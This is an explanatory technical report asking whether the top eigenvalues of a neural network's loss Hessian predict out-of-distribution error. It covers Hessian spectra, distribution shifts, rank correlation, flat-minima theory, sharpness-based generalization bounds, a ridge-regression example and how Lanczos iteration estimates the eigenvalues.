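# Can the top eigenvalues of the loss Hessian predict a neural network's out-of-distribution error?

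## What are loss curvature and out-of-distribution error?

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Its largest eigenvalues measure how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Out-of-distribution error is the fraction of examples the network gets wrong when the data differ systematically from its training data, such as photographs from another camera or tissue slides from another hospital. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, traces the interest in curvature to a 1997 conjecture by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber that linked a network's performance on new data to the curvature of the loss where training ends. If the conjecture also held for out-of-distribution data, it would be useful because anyone with the network and its training set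 could compute the eigenvalues before seeing any new data.

### The loss surface and its Hessian

An image classifier contains millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, denoted together by θ. Given an image, the network outputs a probability for each class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, averaged over the training examples. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training lowers the average loss, L(θ), by repeatedly computing the gradient g (the vector of first derivatives, one per weight) on a small batch of examples and subtracting a small multiple of g from θ.

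The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian H gives the rate at which the slope changes. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At the end of successful training, g is close to zero, so the last term accounts for nearly all of the change in loss. For example, a toy network with two weights might have H = diag(100, 1), meaning 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 in the first weight raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step in the second weight raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. If the loss started near zero, the first step lowers the typical probability on the correct class to about 0.61, while the second lowers it only to about 0.995.

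Real Hessians are symmetric, though not diagonal, so they have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Along each eigenvector, the loss behaves like a parabola whose curvature is the matching eigenvalue. Among all steps of length r, the worst raises the loss by ½λmax r², where λmax is the top eigenvalue. A step in a random direction raises it on average by ½r² times the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) divided by the number of weights. For the toy network with r = 0.1, these increases are 0.5 and about 0.25. In a network with millions of weights, most of which barely affect the loss, the two increases can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the network can be steep by the worst-case measure but flat by the average.

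The parabola approximates the loss only locally, and a trained network is not always at the bottom of one. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) examined the Hessian eigenvalues of a network at the end of training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss still curved downward, had a combined magnitude of 0.434 on the paper's scale, against 0.449 for the positive ones. Because the two nearly cancel, the trace of such a Hessian is close to zero even though the surface is far from flat.

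Some work on robustness also uses "Hessian" and "curvature" for second derivatives with respect to the input pixels. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) shows that adding noise to training images penalizes this input curvature, which it distinguishes from curvature in the weights. In this report, "Hessian" always refers to second derivatives with respect to the weights.

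### The spectrum of a trained classifier

*Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) reports Hessian eigenvalues for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fine-tuned to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network has 23,555,082 weights, so its full Hessian would have about 555 trillion entries, too many to build in practice. Vigna and Bontemps instead used Lanczos iteration, an algorithm that estimates extreme eigenvalues from products of the matrix with chosen vectors. The leading eigenvalues were 828.6, 577.8, 310.7, 243.5, 153.2, 112.5, 58.9 and 20.5, followed by one near zero and a slightly negative one that they attribute to noise. The remaining eigenvalues, called the bulk, had a median of 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the top one. The estimates used 128 images, and the top eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs,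 so only the rough sizes are reliable.

When Vigna and Bontemps moved a network's weights twenty steps through the bulk, avoiding the leading eigenvectors, the loss changed by less than 0.001 and the accuracy on every class changed by no more than 0.2%.

The eight clear outliers for ten classes fit a pattern in which the number of outliers roughly equals the number of classes. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in tiny networks, and Papyan confirmed it on several datasets in a network with 28 million weights. Papyan calls the two numbers "arguably" equal, while *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of outliers at about one fewer than the number of classes. Papyan traced the outliers to the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when the network is treated as linear in its weights. The outliers disappeared when Papyan subtracted from that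 matrix a component built from class-averaged gradients.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, explain how the largest Hessian eigenvalues arise. In most networks the hidden units output zero or a positive number, so their average output is positive, and the gradient of each class score with respect to the weights therefore has a nonzero average over the data. Each of these average gradients adds one direction of high curvature. The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, ignores any constant added to all the scores, and this removes one direction. Ten classes therefore leave nine directions, which matches the nine leading outliers in their CIFAR-10 network with 410,880 weights.

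The bulk has a different origin, and the explanations for it are newer. In a network with no nonlinearity, multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is perfectly flat in the directions of these changes. Kühn and Rosenow found that the usual nonlinearity breaks these symmetries only weakly, so the flat directions acquire a small curvature and become the bulk. An older account attributed part of the bulk to having fewer examples than weights. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the bulk remains when examples far outnumber weights, and derives both the bulk and the outliers from a nearby, highly symmetric version of the same problem.

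The rule of thumb of one outlier per class has known exceptions. Ghorbani and colleagues found more than 99.99% of eigenvalues near zero, as expected, but the outliers shrank drastically in networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales each layer's signals using the statistics of the current batch. Regression has no classes, and in Arjevani's regression example the number of outliers is proportional to the number of input coordinates. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved that in a deep linear network, the ratio of the large eigenvalues to the smaller nonzero ones grows in proportion to the number of layers, even on perfectly balanced data. So the top eigenvalue reflects the architecture and the task, as well as whatever it may reveal about the solution.

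### Error on familiar and unfamiliar data

Suppose the training examples, inputs X with labels Y, come from a probability distribution P_train(X, Y). In-distribution (ID) error is the network's error rate on new examples from P_train. Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is its error rate on examples from some other distribution P_test. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define the problem this way in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and warn that no network can generalize to a P_test that bears no resemblance to P_train. Any claim about OOD error therefore applies only to particular shifts from P_train to P_test.

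Corrupted inputs are the simplest case. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five severities. *ODF-Net* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images classified 52.3% of glass-blurred images correctly, and the larger ResNet-50 classified 50.4% correctly. Repeated runs varied by about three percentage points, so the difference between the two networks could be due to chance.

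In a new domain, the data come from a different source. In one dataset from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), networks learn to spot tumors in tissue slides from some hospitals and are then tested on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, so the ID error is 6.8%, the OOD error is 29.7% and the gap is 22.9 points. The standard deviation of the OOD accuracy across repeated training runs was 6.4 points. Networks trained the same way can therefore differ a good deal in how well they handle the new hospital, and a useful predictor would have to pick out the better ones.

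Koh and colleagues note that a gap like this may arise because the new data is harder. For example, wheat heads are more difficult to detect where the wheat grows densely, regardless of what the network was trained on. To control for this, they prefer to train a second network on a mixture that includes data from P_test and score both networks on P_test. For the tumor slides, they instead used held-out data from the training domain as the comparison, so the 22.9 points may include some difference in difficulty.

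A broken spurious correlation is a subtler shift, because everything in the test images also appears in training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, while the test birds of each type are split evenly between the two backgrounds. A network can therefore classify most training images correctly from the background alone. The standard ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified essentially every training image correctly, including those in the rare combinations, so its training error did not reveal the weakness.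 Cases like this are why people look for other properties of the trained network, such as curvature, that might predict out-of-distribution error.

When a network is tested on classes that were absent from training, there is no error rate left to estimate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Both possible answers are wrong, so every such classifier has an error rate of 100% on airplanes. It would help if the system could detect such inputs, by scoring each input and declining to answer when the score passes a threshold, but detection is also hard. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its internal features. The score separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance (0.537, where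 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), because training had not required features that tell dogs from cats.

Researchers disagree about which shifted inputs a classifier should handle and which it should flag. In covariate shift, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such inputs as ones the classifier should still label correctly, and reserves detection for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some covariate shifts leave the task ill-posed even though the classes are unchanged, and that a system should flag those inputs too. This seems right for images too damaged for anyone to label, but for milder damage an error estimate is still more informative than a flag.

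### Three claims in one question

"Can curvature predict OOD error?" has at least three meanings, and they call for different data.

| Claim | What curvature would rank | Data for computing it | Data for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-network | Several networks facing one shift | The labeled training set | One labeled OOD test set, scored with every network |
| Between-dataset | Several datasets facing one network | Inputs from each new dataset | Labels for every dataset |
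| Per-input | Single inputs to one network | The input itself, with or without training data for comparison | For each input, whether the network erred or whether the input was OOD |

The between-network claim is the most ambitious in one respect, because the prediction uses no data from the new distribution. Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by the test data they require, and list flatness among the properties that people study when no test data exist.

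The Hessian of the training loss cannot test the between-dataset claim by itself, because a network has only one such Hessian, and its top eigenvalue is the same for every new dataset. The curvature has to be recomputed on each one. It does change with the data, and Papyan found a clear difference in magnitude between Hessians on training and test images even without a deliberate shift. Computing the loss requires labels, though, and anyone who has labels can count the errors directly. The network's own output probabilities can replace the labels. Kühn and Rosenow note that, for cross-entropy, the Hessian of this substitute loss equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which does not depend on the true labels. This matrix omits the part of the true Hessian that is weighted by the network's output errors, so it is least accurate where the network does badly.

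Only the per-input claim applies to unseen classes, where ranking classifiers by error is pointless. Evidence for one claim does not support the others. For example, a measure might rank fifty networks perfectly by their error on blurred images and still have the same value for every image given to any one network.

### Rank correlation

Most tests of these claims compare how networks rank by curvature with how they rank by OOD error. Suppose four networks, A to D, have top eigenvalues of 20, 50, 90 and 200 and OOD errors of 24%, 31%, 28% and 40%. In five of the six possible pairs, the network with the higher curvature also has the higher error; the exception is B and C. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Spearman's ρ uses each network's position in the two rankings. Its formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²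 − 1)), where d is the difference between a network's two ranks and n is the number of networks. B and C each differ by one rank, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Both coefficients run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, with values near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The sign flips if a researcher correlates curvature with accuracy instead of error.

Four networks are far too few to rule out chance. Of the 24 possible orderings of their errors, four give a τ of 0.67 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this good one time in six. Even a τ of 1 across hundreds of networks would not determine the size of the errors. Neither coefficient would change if every eigenvalue were ten times larger, or if network D failed on 90% of the images instead of 40%.

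## Why would steep curvature predict failure under a shift?

The loss surface depends on the data as well as the network, so a shift in the data changes the surface while the trained weights stay the same. If the surface only moves slightly to one side, weights that were at the bottom of a valley are now partway up its wall. The same move should therefore increase the loss more in a steep valley than in a broad one.

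### The quadratic case

Suppose that the training loss near the trained weights θ* is exactly quadratic:

L_train(θ) = L₀ + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

Suppose also that the loss on the new data is the same surface moved by a vector δ, so that its minimum lies at θ* + δ:

L_new(θ) = L₀ + ½(θ − θ* − δ)ᵀH(θ − θ* − δ).

At θ = θ*, the shift raises the loss from L₀ to L₀ + ½δᵀHδ. This increase equals ½Σλᵢcᵢ², where cᵢ is the component of δ along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. It is at most ½λmax‖δ‖², reached only when δ points along the top eigenvector.

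The derivation bears on the between-network claim alone, because H is the same for every new dataset.

Even in a comparison between networks, λmax gives only the largest rise in loss for a move of a given size. Take the earlier toy network, with H = diag(100, 1), and a second one with H = diag(10, 10). If the minimum moves by δ = (0.1, 0), the loss rises by 0.5 in the first network and by 0.05 in the second. If it moves by δ = (0, 0.1), the loss rises by 0.005 in the first and by 0.05 in the second. The first network has ten times the top eigenvalue, but its loss rises ten times as much or a tenth as much depending on the direction of the move. Its loss rises more than the second network's when δ lies more than about 17.5 degrees from its flat axis, which happens about four times in five if every direction is equally likely.

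### From description length to shifted surfaces

The preference for flat minima began with an argument about fresh data from the training distribution. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) and *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region need only a few digits each, because rounding them barely changes the error. A network that takes fewer bits to write down is simpler, and simpler networks should overfit less. This argument gives no particular reason to expect good performance on data from a different distribution.

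Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* to explain why networks trained on large batches of examples did worse on test data. They trained each of six networks twice on digits, speech or small photographs, first with batches of 256 examples and then with batches of a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find in a small box around the weights, divided by one plus the loss at those weights. For a small enough box, this measure is related to λmax. The large-batch versions were roughly 9 to 220 times sharper, and their test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower.

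The increase in sharpness did not track the loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, a 167-fold increase in sharpness went with a loss of 0.2 points, while a 9-fold increase on one of the photograph tasks went with a loss of 3.1. When Keskar and colleagues added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, one large-batch network matched its small-batch counterpart (90.3% against 89.8%). Its sharpness was still 469, compared with 9 for the small-batch version trained without the extra images. Batch size also changes more than sharpness. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training, and closed it by adjusting that number. Their paper, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), fairly describes the earlier finding as a correlation between sharpness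 and poor generalization.

By 2018 the standard explanation was that the test surface is shifted relative to the training surface. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) plotted training loss and test error over two-dimensional slices of weight space and found that the two surfaces had similar shapes but were slightly offset. Averaging the weights from several points late in training produced a network nearer the middle of the flat region. This network had a slightly higher training loss than the unaveraged one but a lower test error, as expected if the test surface is shifted.

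In *Asymmetric Valleys*, He, Huang and Yuan (2019) tested the assumption that the test loss is roughly the training loss shifted sideways in weight space. They varied a trained CIFAR-10 classifier's weights along one direction and compared the training and test loss curves after removing any difference in height. The largest gap between the curves was 0.223, and sliding one curve sideways by 0.4 reduced it to 0.0335. They report similar results for other directions, networks and datasets. This is the most direct support for the assumption, though it covers only single directions in weight space and test images from the training distribution.

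In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to other distributions. They reasoned that training and test surfaces differ more when the data come from different domains, and conjectured that flat minima should then have a larger advantage than on data from the training distribution. The conjecture is natural, but a larger difference also makes every premise of the derivation harder to justify.

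### Premises that can fail

The derivation requires the surface to keep its shape. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, so it does not depend on the labels. If the inputs stay the same while the labels switch from one linear rule to another, the surface moves sideways without changing shape. Under covariate shift, where only the inputs change, the surface changes shape around a fixed minimum if a linear rule fits the data perfectly. The moved-surface picture therefore fits changes in labeling better than it fits blurred images or new cameras, at least in this simple model. For deep networks, Papyan's finding that Hessians on training and test images differ in magnitude suggests that the shape is not quite constant even without a deliberate shift.

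The displacement must also be small, because a parabola describes the surface only near the trained weights. Haowei He and colleagues found directions in which the loss climbs much faster on one side than on the other. In one example, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the trained weights, the slope was below 0.2 on the gentle side and above 1.5 on the steep side. A quadratic has the same curvature on both sides, so the Hessian cannot capture this difference. They also prove that if the surface is equally likely to move either way, weights placed toward the gentle side have a lower expected loss than the exact minimum.

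λmax matters only if δ has a sizable component along the top eigenvector. In a network with p weights, a random δ has on average only 1/p of its squared length along any one eigenvector. In the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps fine-tuned, the bulk eigenvalues are tiny, but there are more than 23 million of them. If their median is typical, the bulk contributes about 380 times as much to the rise in loss as the top eigenvalue does for a random δ. Keskar and colleagues likewise found that the loss around their sharp solutions rose steeply only within a subspace with about 5% of the dimensions.

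The direction in which a real shift moves the minimum depends on what changes in the data, so it isn't random. The leading eigenvectors are largely directions that raise or lower the score of a whole class. A shift that makes one class more common could well move the minimum along them, while a change of background or texture might not.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that δ is the same for every network under comparison. Changing the units of a weight shows how this premise can fail. Measuring the weight in a unit ten times larger makes its numerical value and displacement ten times smaller, and the curvature along it 100 times larger. The rise in loss is unchanged because the network computes the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* uses a symmetry of this kind in networks of rectifiers (units that output zero or a positive number) to build equivalent networks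 with arbitrarily sharper minima. These networks make identical predictions on any new data, so their displacements must differ enough to cancel the difference in curvature.

The premise can fail without any change of units. Suppose the surface still moves without changing shape, but the new data produce the same slope s at the trained weights of every network, instead of the same displacement. Along a direction with curvature λ, the minimum has then moved by s/λ, and the rise is ½λ(s/λ)² = s²/(2λ). For a slope of 1, the rise is 0.005 at a curvature of 100 and 0.5 at a curvature of 1. The rise is now a hundred times smaller for the steep network, which is one argument that flat directions are the dangerous ones. The sign of the predicted correlation therefore depends on whether real shifts come closer to a shared displacement or a shared slope, which is an empirical question.

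The same rise in average loss can also produce different error rates, depending on how it is spread across examples. Suppose the average loss rises from near zero to 0.5. If the rise is spread evenly, the probability on the correct class stays above one half for every example, and the network makes no errors. If the whole rise comes from a tenth of the examples, their loss is about 5, their probability on the correct class is below 0.01, and the error rate is 10%.

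### The robust-risk bound

Cha and colleagues replaced the sketch of a moving valley with a theorem that does not need δ at all. The setting is a network trained on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and tested on another, such as pencil sketches. They define the robust risk of weights θ as the worst training loss within a distance γ:

R_γ(θ) = max L_train(θ + Δ) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ.

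At the minimum of a quadratic loss, this equals L₀ + ½λmaxγ². The top eigenvalue enters only through this quadratic approximation, and the theorem itself contains no eigenvalues. It states that, with probability at least 1 − q over the draw of the training data,

test loss < R_γ(θ) + ½Div + max_k √[(v_k ln(n/v_k) + ln(N/q))/n].

Div is the divergence between a training domain and the test domain, averaged over the training domains. For each pair of domains, it is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two domains. In the last term, n is the number of training examples and N is the number of patches needed to cover the space of possible weights. If that space has p dimensions, N is (diameter/γ)^p, rounded up. The VC dimension of patch k, v_k, is the largest number of examples that networks in the patch can label in every possible way.

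The theorem assumes a loss bounded between 0 and 1, but ordinary cross-entropy is unbounded. It also assumes that the same labeling rule holds in every domain, which makes the shift a covariate shift. The theorem does not simply formalize the moved-surface argument, because the surface of a perfectly specified linear model does not move under covariate shift.

The bound is also too loose to constrain a real network. Almost every sketch is a line drawing and almost no photograph is, so the divergence between these domains is close to 2. That makes the second term close to 1, which is already the largest possible loss. The third term is even larger. Cha and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with about 23 million weights, and one of their datasets has about 10,000 images. Even if the weight space were only ten times as wide as γ, ln N would be about 53 million, and that alone would push the third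 term above 70. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that this term grows without limit as γ approaches zero, and attribute the problem to a loose step in the proof.

For networks of one architecture, the second and third terms are identical, so a network with a lower robust risk has a lower bound, but it may not have a lower test loss. Robust risks of 0.2 and 0.4 would give two bounds above 70, which are consistent with any pair of test losses between 0 and 1. The robust risk is also never lower than the ordinary training loss, so the first term cannot make the theorem's bound tighter than a standard one. Any improvement has to come from analyzing small patches of weight space instead of the whole space.

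A second theorem bounds the test loss of the weights that minimize the robust risk. Their test loss exceeds the best achievable test loss by at most their robust risk minus the lowest training loss, plus the full average divergence and two confidence terms. This supports training for flatness more than it supports using curvature as a predictor, because the theorem applies only to those weights and does not compare networks produced by ordinary training.

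### The robustness bound

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, based on the input space. It first divides the space of labeled examples into K cells. The robustness constant ε is the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example in the same cell. When ε is small, the network has similar loss on similar examples.

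They then compare how the training and test data fill the cells. If three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the training examples and 40%, 30% and 30% of the test examples, the absolute differences add up to D = 0.2. A shift that moves examples only within their cells leaves D at zero, and its effect has to show up in ε. With M as the largest possible loss and n examples in each sample, the bound is

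test loss ≤ L_train(θ) + M·D + 2ε + 3M√[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/q))/n],

again with probability at least 1 − q. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K. In one of their synthetic experiments, Zou and colleagues used 500 training points and set K to 1,000, which makes the last term alone about 5M, or five times the largest possible loss. Their aim there was to show that the term stays constant as the network grows, whereas the corresponding term in an older bound keeps increasing.

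Curvature enters when they replace ε, which depends on unseen examples, with a quantity that the training set determines. They define sharpness as the squared length of the weight vector times the trace of the Hessian:

κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H).

A linear score f = w·x shows why κ includes the weight norm. Let a be the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The curvature of the loss with respect to the input is then a‖w‖², and the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights is a‖x‖². Multiplying the trace by ‖w‖² gives ‖x‖² times the input curvature. So κ converts sensitivity to the weights into sensitivity to the input, which is what matters when the data shift.

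Zou and colleagues prove a version of this for random ReLU features, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, so that training changes only the output weights. Within each cell, they expand the loss around its lowest point, where the gradient with respect to the input is zero. If the worst training example in a cell is never more than r away from that point, and B limits how fast the input curvature changes, then

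ε ≤ ½r²(n′κ + (4/3)Br),

apart from a correction that shrinks as the hidden layer widens. The inequality holds only with some probability over the random features. The factor n′ can be as large as the number of training examples, because ε depends on the worst example while κ averages over all of them.

One step in the proof needs a stronger assumption than the theorem lists. The proof assumes that the largest difference in a cell is between the worst training example and the lowest-loss point. This is correct only if no unseen example in the cell has a higher loss than the worst training example, but such higher-loss examples are the main worry under a shift.

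Even if the bound held for deep networks, it would depend on κ rather than λmax. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the top eigenvalue is less than 1% of the trace, by the earlier estimate. Weight norms can also make κ rank two networks in the opposite order from λmax. For example, the Hessians diag(100, 1) and diag(10, 10) have traces of 101 and 20, but multiplying these by squared weight norms of 1 and 10 gives κ values of 101 and 200. Zou and colleagues therefore used κ rather than λmax to compare networks on rotated digits.

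### Ridge regression

Ridge regression, which Zou and colleagues use as their worked example, separates the two measures completely. It fits a linear rule by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

(1/2n)‖Xθ − y‖² + (β/2)‖θ‖².

The solution is θ̂ = (XᵀX + nβI)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the Hessian of the penalized loss is XᵀX/n + βI. Raising β by 1 raises every eigenvalue by 1, including λmax. Once β is large, the trace grows in proportion to β and the squared weight norm falls as 1/β², so κ falls as 1/β. (The appendix adds β to the trace where it should add β times the number of weights, but the growth is linear either way.) A heavier penalty therefore makes the solution flatter as measured by κ, the quantity in the bound, but steeper as measured by λmax.

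Zou and colleagues trained on 50 points from one linear rule, then rotated the rule step by step while keeping the distribution of inputs the same. The test loss peaked near 180 degrees, where the rule had reversed. Between β = 0 and β = 2, a heavier penalty made the loss rise less, but above β = 4 the model fit even the original rule poorly.

Weights whose loss increases less under a shift can still have a higher total loss. With unlimited data and standardized, uncorrelated inputs, β = 1 halves the weights. The loss then increases less at every angle, but the total loss is lower than with the full weights only once the rule has turned by more than about 41 degrees.

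Suppose the model has a single weight, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the training labels follow y = x. The fitted weight is then 1/(1 + β), λmax is 1 + β, and κ is 1/(1 + β). The losses below exclude the penalty.

| β | Fitted weight | λmax | κ | Loss on y = x | Loss on y = −x | Loss on y = 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
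| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 1.531 |

When the rule reverses to y = −x, the model with the highest top eigenvalue has the lowest loss, and κ ranks the three models correctly. When the rule steepens to y = 2x, the order of the losses flips, so λmax ranks the models correctly and κ ranks them backward. Both results come mainly from the penalty shrinking the weight, rather than from the steepness of the loss around the minimum. Shrinking the weight helps if the new rule's weight is smaller or negative and hurts if it is larger. Without the penalty term, the Hessian is 1 for all three models and cannot rank them. An upper bound that falls with κ is compatible with both shifts, because it caps each loss without fixing how far below the cap the loss lies.

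## How does Lanczos iteration find the top eigenvalues?

The Hessian of the ridge model with one weight is a single number. For a network with 25 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-50, the Hessian has 625 trillion entries, which would fill 2.5 petabytes at four bytes each, or half that with only one copy of each symmetric pair. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, calculated about 20 terabytes for a network with 3.3 million weights. Finding all the eigenvalues would be harder still, because the number of operations in the standard methods grows with the cube of the number of weights, reaching about 10²² for 25 million weights. Lanczos iteration avoids both problems because it needs only the products of the Hessian with a few dozen vectors, and each product takes a few times as much computation as a gradient.

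### Hessian-vector products

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, started from the fact that the Hessian is the rate of change of the gradient. If the weights move a small distance r along a vector v, the gradient changes by

∇L(θ + rv) − ∇L(θ) = rHv + O(r²).

Dividing by r and letting r go to zero gives

Hv = d/dr ∇L(θ + rv), evaluated at r = 0.

The right-hand side is a vector with one entry per weight, and computing it doesn't require the matrix. Hv is also the gradient of the scalar gᵀv, with v held constant. Entry i of that gradient is ∂/∂θᵢ Σⱼgⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ(∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)vⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. A program can therefore find Hv by computing the gradient g, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the result.

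For example, the loss L = θ₁²θ₂ has the gradient (2θ₁θ₂, θ₁²). The dot product of this gradient with v = (1, 2) is 2θ₁θ₂ + 2θ₁², and the gradient of that dot product is (2θ₂ + 4θ₁, 2θ₁). At θ = (1, 3) this equals (10, 2). The full Hessian at that point has rows (6, 2) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by v also gives (10, 2).

A cruder method is to compute the gradient before and after moving the weights by a small multiple r of the vector, then divide the difference by r. Pearlmutter warned that this loses precision. If r is large, the O(r²) term matters, and if r is small, the computer adds tiny numbers to large ones and then subtracts two nearly equal gradients. In a network with 25 million weights, a vector of length 1 has entries of about 0.0002, so r = 0.001 changes each weight by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Near 0.1, 32-bit numbers are about 7 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding can distort the change in a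 weight of that size by 2%. Pearlmutter's method instead applies the rules of differentiation to every step of the gradient calculation, which leaves only the errors of normal arithmetic.

The time and memory needed for one Hessian-vector product grow in proportion to the number of weights. In theory, computing a gradient takes about twice as long as evaluating the loss, and a Hessian-vector product takes about four times as long as evaluating the loss. A post in ICLR Blogposts, a series attached to a machine-learning conference, tested this prediction on one Nvidia A100 processor. In the JAX framework, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient for an image classifier, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long as a gradient for the vision transformer and BERT, which the post tentatively attributes to immature software.

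The memory needed depends on how the program differentiates the second time. Backpropagation works backward from the loss, so it has to store the intermediate values of the loss calculation. Backpropagating a second time also requires storing the intermediate values of the gradient calculation. The program can instead carry the derivative along v forward through the gradient calculation, which needs only the stored values from the loss calculation.

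The training loss is an average over examples, and so is Hv, which means that one exact product requires a full pass through the training set. Each product takes as much computation as two to three gradients, so computing 40 products takes as much as computing gradients over the full training set 80 to 120 times. Many researchers, including Alain and colleagues, therefore use a subset of the data, although this introduces error.

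### The steps of the iteration

Lanczos iteration builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, and so on, and records how the Hessian acts on them.

1. Choose a random vector b and set q₁ = b/‖b‖.
2. Multiply by the Hessian: w = Hqₖ.
3. Record the curvature along qₖ: αₖ = qₖᵀw.
4. Subtract the parts of w that lie along the last two vectors, leaving w − αₖqₖ − βₖ₋₁qₖ₋₁. In the first round there is only one vector to subtract.
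5. Record the length of what remains as βₖ, divide by it to get qₖ₊₁, and return to step 2.

After m rounds, the program builds a small matrix T with α₁ to αₘ on the diagonal, β₁ to βₘ₋₁ just above and just below it, and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of this tridiagonal matrix, called Ritz values, are the estimates of the Hessian's eigenvalues. T has only a few dozen rows, so a standard routine finds its eigenvalues almost instantly.

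Subtracting two projections is enough because the Hessian is symmetric, so the overlap of Hqₖ with an older vector qⱼ equals the overlap of Hqⱼ with qₖ. The product Hqⱼ is a combination of q₁ to qⱼ₊₁, which are all perpendicular to qₖ when j is less than k − 1. The older overlaps are therefore already zero in exact arithmetic.

The largest Ritz value is the highest curvature xᵀHx/xᵀx among all linear combinations x of the vectors b, Hb, H²b, …, Hᵐ⁻¹b (Urschel, 2020, *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*). In exact arithmetic, this estimate therefore never exceeds λmax and never falls as m grows, so a run stopped before it converges makes the network look flatter than it is.

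With H = diag(10, 4, 1) and the starting vector q₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the first product is Hq₁ = (10, 4, 1)/√3, so α₁ = (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5. Subtracting 5q₁ leaves (5, −1, −4)/√3, whose length is β₁ = √14 ≈ 3.74, and dividing by that length gives q₂ = (5, −1, −4)/√42. The second product is Hq₂ = (50, −4, −4)/√42, so α₂ = 270/42 ≈ 6.43. T now has the rows (5, 3.74) and (3.74, 6.43), and its eigenvalues are 9.52 and 1.91. After two products, the larger one is within 5% of H's top eigenvalue, 10.

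Power iteration is a simpler method that multiplies by H over and over and takes the curvature along the latest vector. It needs the same products but learns less from them:

| Products | Power iteration | Lanczos iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.10 | 9.52 |
| 3 | 9.85 | 10 |

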